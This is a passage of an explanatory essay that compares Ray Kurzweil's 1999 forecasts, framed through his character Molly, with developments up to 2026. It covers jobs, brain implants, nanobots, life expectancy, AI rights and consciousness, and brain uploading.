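Kurzweil also expected a growing struggle over intellectual property, and that has come early too. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Mathematicians are arguing about whether to credit AI for its contributions, which about half of new mathematics papers disclosed, Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026. Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author, but thousands of mathematicians have signed a declaration that reserves authorship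 for humans.

### Work

The forecast about jobs is nowhere near coming true. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization counts roughly 900 million people working in agriculture, about a quarter of the world's workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts more than 12 million factory employees in the United States alone. Driverless taxis have replaced some drivers in a few cities, but people still drive most vehicles that carry goods or passengers.

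Kurzweil expected machines to take over physical work first, leaving people to study, teach and litigate. In 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still pick fruit. He also expected the world's population to level off at about 12 billion by 2029. The population is now a little over 8 billion, and the UN projected in 2024 that it would peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

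### Implants and nanobots

Kurzweil expects that by 2029, high-bandwidth connections to the brain will be able to bypass or replace the work of whole regions, including those for long-term memory. He writes that cochlear implants will be "ubiquitous", even among people with normal hearing. Molly has spinal implants that let her feel virtual touch, though she admits they have a few glitches and have not quite caught on.

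More than a million people have received cochlear implants, but doctors fit them to treat hearing loss. Brain implants that read a person's intentions are much rarer. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink announced in November 2026 that it had worked with more than 30 participants. A surgical robot threads flexible electrodes into the brain, and software translates the activity of nearby neurons into computer commands, so a paralyzed person can move a cursor or type. The device does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech.

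According to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (Jin, 2026), Neuralink trained an AI system on 50,000 hours of brain signals and reported faster cursor control than able-bodied users achieve. In November the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, may be eligible. Neuralink's implant is still experimental, and no product gives a healthy person better memory or reasoning.

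In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a startup working on an alternative. It wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles through the nose. Magnetic coils in a cap would use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* that the company has raised $27 million, is experimenting on mice and showed a cap that did not work.

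These particles carry no computers and cannot act without the cap, so they are not nanobots. Kurzweil's nanobots of 2029 have "microbrains" with the speed and capacity of a human brain. In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described robots that are among the smallest so far to have a processor, sensors and the ability to swim. Each is about 200 by 300 micrometers, at least 20 times too wide for the smallest blood vessels, and its processor can run only very simple programs. Doctors have no robots like Molly's, which patrol her blood and report infections to the Web.

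### Length of life

Kurzweil predicted that life expectancy would pass 100 by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029. American life expectancy at birth was 76.7 years in 1999, 78.8 in 2019 and 79.0 in 2024, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Reaching 120 by 2029 would require an increase of about 41 years in the five years after 2024, compared with 2.3 years over the previous 25.

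These figures are based on current death rates, so a child born today could live much longer if medicine improves. But the trend offers little support for Kurzweil's forecasts. The demographer S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found in 2024 that gains in life expectancy in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. They judged it unlikely that more than 15 percent of women or 5 percent of men would live to 100 this century unless researchers learn to slow aging.

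Kurzweil now expects aging to stop being a one-way process within about a decade, according to *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026). That would be in the mid-2030s, well after he originally expected lifespans to exceed a century.

### Rights and consciousness

In Molly's 2029, George has invented an algorithm for detecting unhealthy cells, but Molly holds the patent because he "needed a responsible agent". This is close to present law. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor, and the UK Supreme Court ruled the same way in 2023. A person who contributes enough to an invention made with AI can still patent it, but she cannot just put her name on a machine's work, as Molly seems to have done.

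Molly also describes virtual magistrates who make most decisions while a human judge remains officially in charge. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews its decisions.

Kurzweil forecasts only that discussion of machine rights will be growing and that the law will not yet fully recognize them. That discussion is growing, but Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against granting AI legal personhood. The protections that exist come from companies. Since August 2025, for instance, Anthropic has let some of its models end conversations with persistently abusive users, in case the models have interests that matter.

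Acceptance of machines' claims to be conscious is further off. In May 2024, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults when AI systems with subjective experience would exist. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that they already did and a 25 percent chance that they would by 2034. The public's medians were 5 and 30 percent. AI assistants usually don't claim to be conscious, because companies train most of them to deny it or to say they are unsure.

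Opinion on machine consciousness could change fast. In Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, expects many and perhaps most researchers to regard AI systems as serious candidates for consciousness relatively soon. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, insists in the same article that AI systems are not conscious and must stay that way. Kurzweil forecast that most people would accept machines as conscious by 2029, which looks unlikely while the companies that build them disagree.

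### From mapped brains to uploaded people

Molly's life as software depends on scanning a whole human brain. Kurzweil expects researchers to have decoded many of the brain's specialized regions by 2029, though fewer than half. So far, they have mapped the complete wiring only of much smaller brains. In 2024, the FlyWire project published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

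A team from Harvard and Google mapped one cubic millimeter of human cortex in 2024, which took 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data. A whole brain has more than a million times that volume, so a scan at the same resolution would fill between one and two trillion gigabytes, not counting the three backups that the law requires in Molly's 2099. The method also works only on dead tissue, which technicians cut into thousands of thin slices.

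Brain simulations now include many more neurons than brain maps do. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse cortex with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion connections on the supercomputer Fugaku. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a person has. But the group estimated the connections between regions from brain scans too coarse to show single neurons, so the model doesn't contain any person's memories.

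Uploading would require knowing a particular person's neural wiring, the strength of each connection and enough of the brain's chemistry to reproduce how it worked. Biologists published the wiring of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything a living worm does. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle, and the law of accelerating returns can't be used to predict when the other obstacles will be overcome.

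### Kurzweil's dates since 1999

In all three books, Kurzweil predicts that machines will pass the Turing test by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) added 2045 as the date of the Singularity and called the end of the 2030s a conservative estimate for uploading. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the 2045 date. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported that he still stood by 2029 and 2045, and that he expected people to multiply their intelligence a millionfold by merging with AI. The merger now seems to come about half a century earlier than it did in his 1999 book, although 2099 was only one of the years in which he chose to visit Molly, and she had become software well before then.

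Kurzweil's reasoning for 2029 has changed more than the date, and progress looks on schedule partly because he has lowered the target. In 1999 he estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In an interview with Science Friday, he recalled calculating that matching human ability would take about a trillion calculations per second and that this would come in 2029, and said "we're right on that track". He may have meant a trillion per dollar, but even then $1,000 would buy only 10¹⁵ calculations per second, one twenty-thousandth of the 2 × 10¹⁹ he originally forecast for 2029.

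The argument for 2045 is weaker. Kurzweil chose that year because he expects the computing power people produce in it to be a billion times greater than all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that nothing explains why a profound change should come only at that level, when he already expects extraordinary machines in the early 2030s. Some people in Silicon Valley think the Singularity has already arrived, and *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reports that industry leaders think AI is driving change faster than people can keep up. But Kurzweil's Singularity also requires people to merge with machines, and nothing like Molly's merger has begun.

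### The order of events

In the 1999 book, bodies and machines change together. By 2029 Molly's aging has slowed, her implants help her study, and George has become wise and gentle. Kurzweil expected this because he thought engineers would build intelligent machines largely by reverse engineering the brain. In doing the research that produced George, they would also have learned how to repair, extend and eventually copy Molly.

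Engineers instead trained neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and other data. These systems learned to converse and prove theorems, although nobody could say in detail how a brain does either. George's counterparts therefore arrived earlier than forecast, but building them did not give engineers the knowledge needed to upload a mind. A machine that passes the Turing test in 2026 is much weaker evidence for the rest of Molly's story than one built by copying a brain would have been.

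Kurzweil has adapted to this order in his 2024 book, where superhuman AI will help people design the interfaces that expand their brains. AI may well shorten the search for devices and drugs, but it cannot do as much to shorten the years doctors must spend observing their effects on patients. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024, and nearly three years later it is only starting its pivotal trial.

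The delay matters to anyone of Molly's age. An American woman who was twenty in 1999 is now 47 and, at current death rates, can expect to live until the early 2060s. Molly reaches 2099 because medicine keeps her young until technicians can scan her. To reach 2099, a real woman her age would need either that medicine or the scanning within about 35 years.
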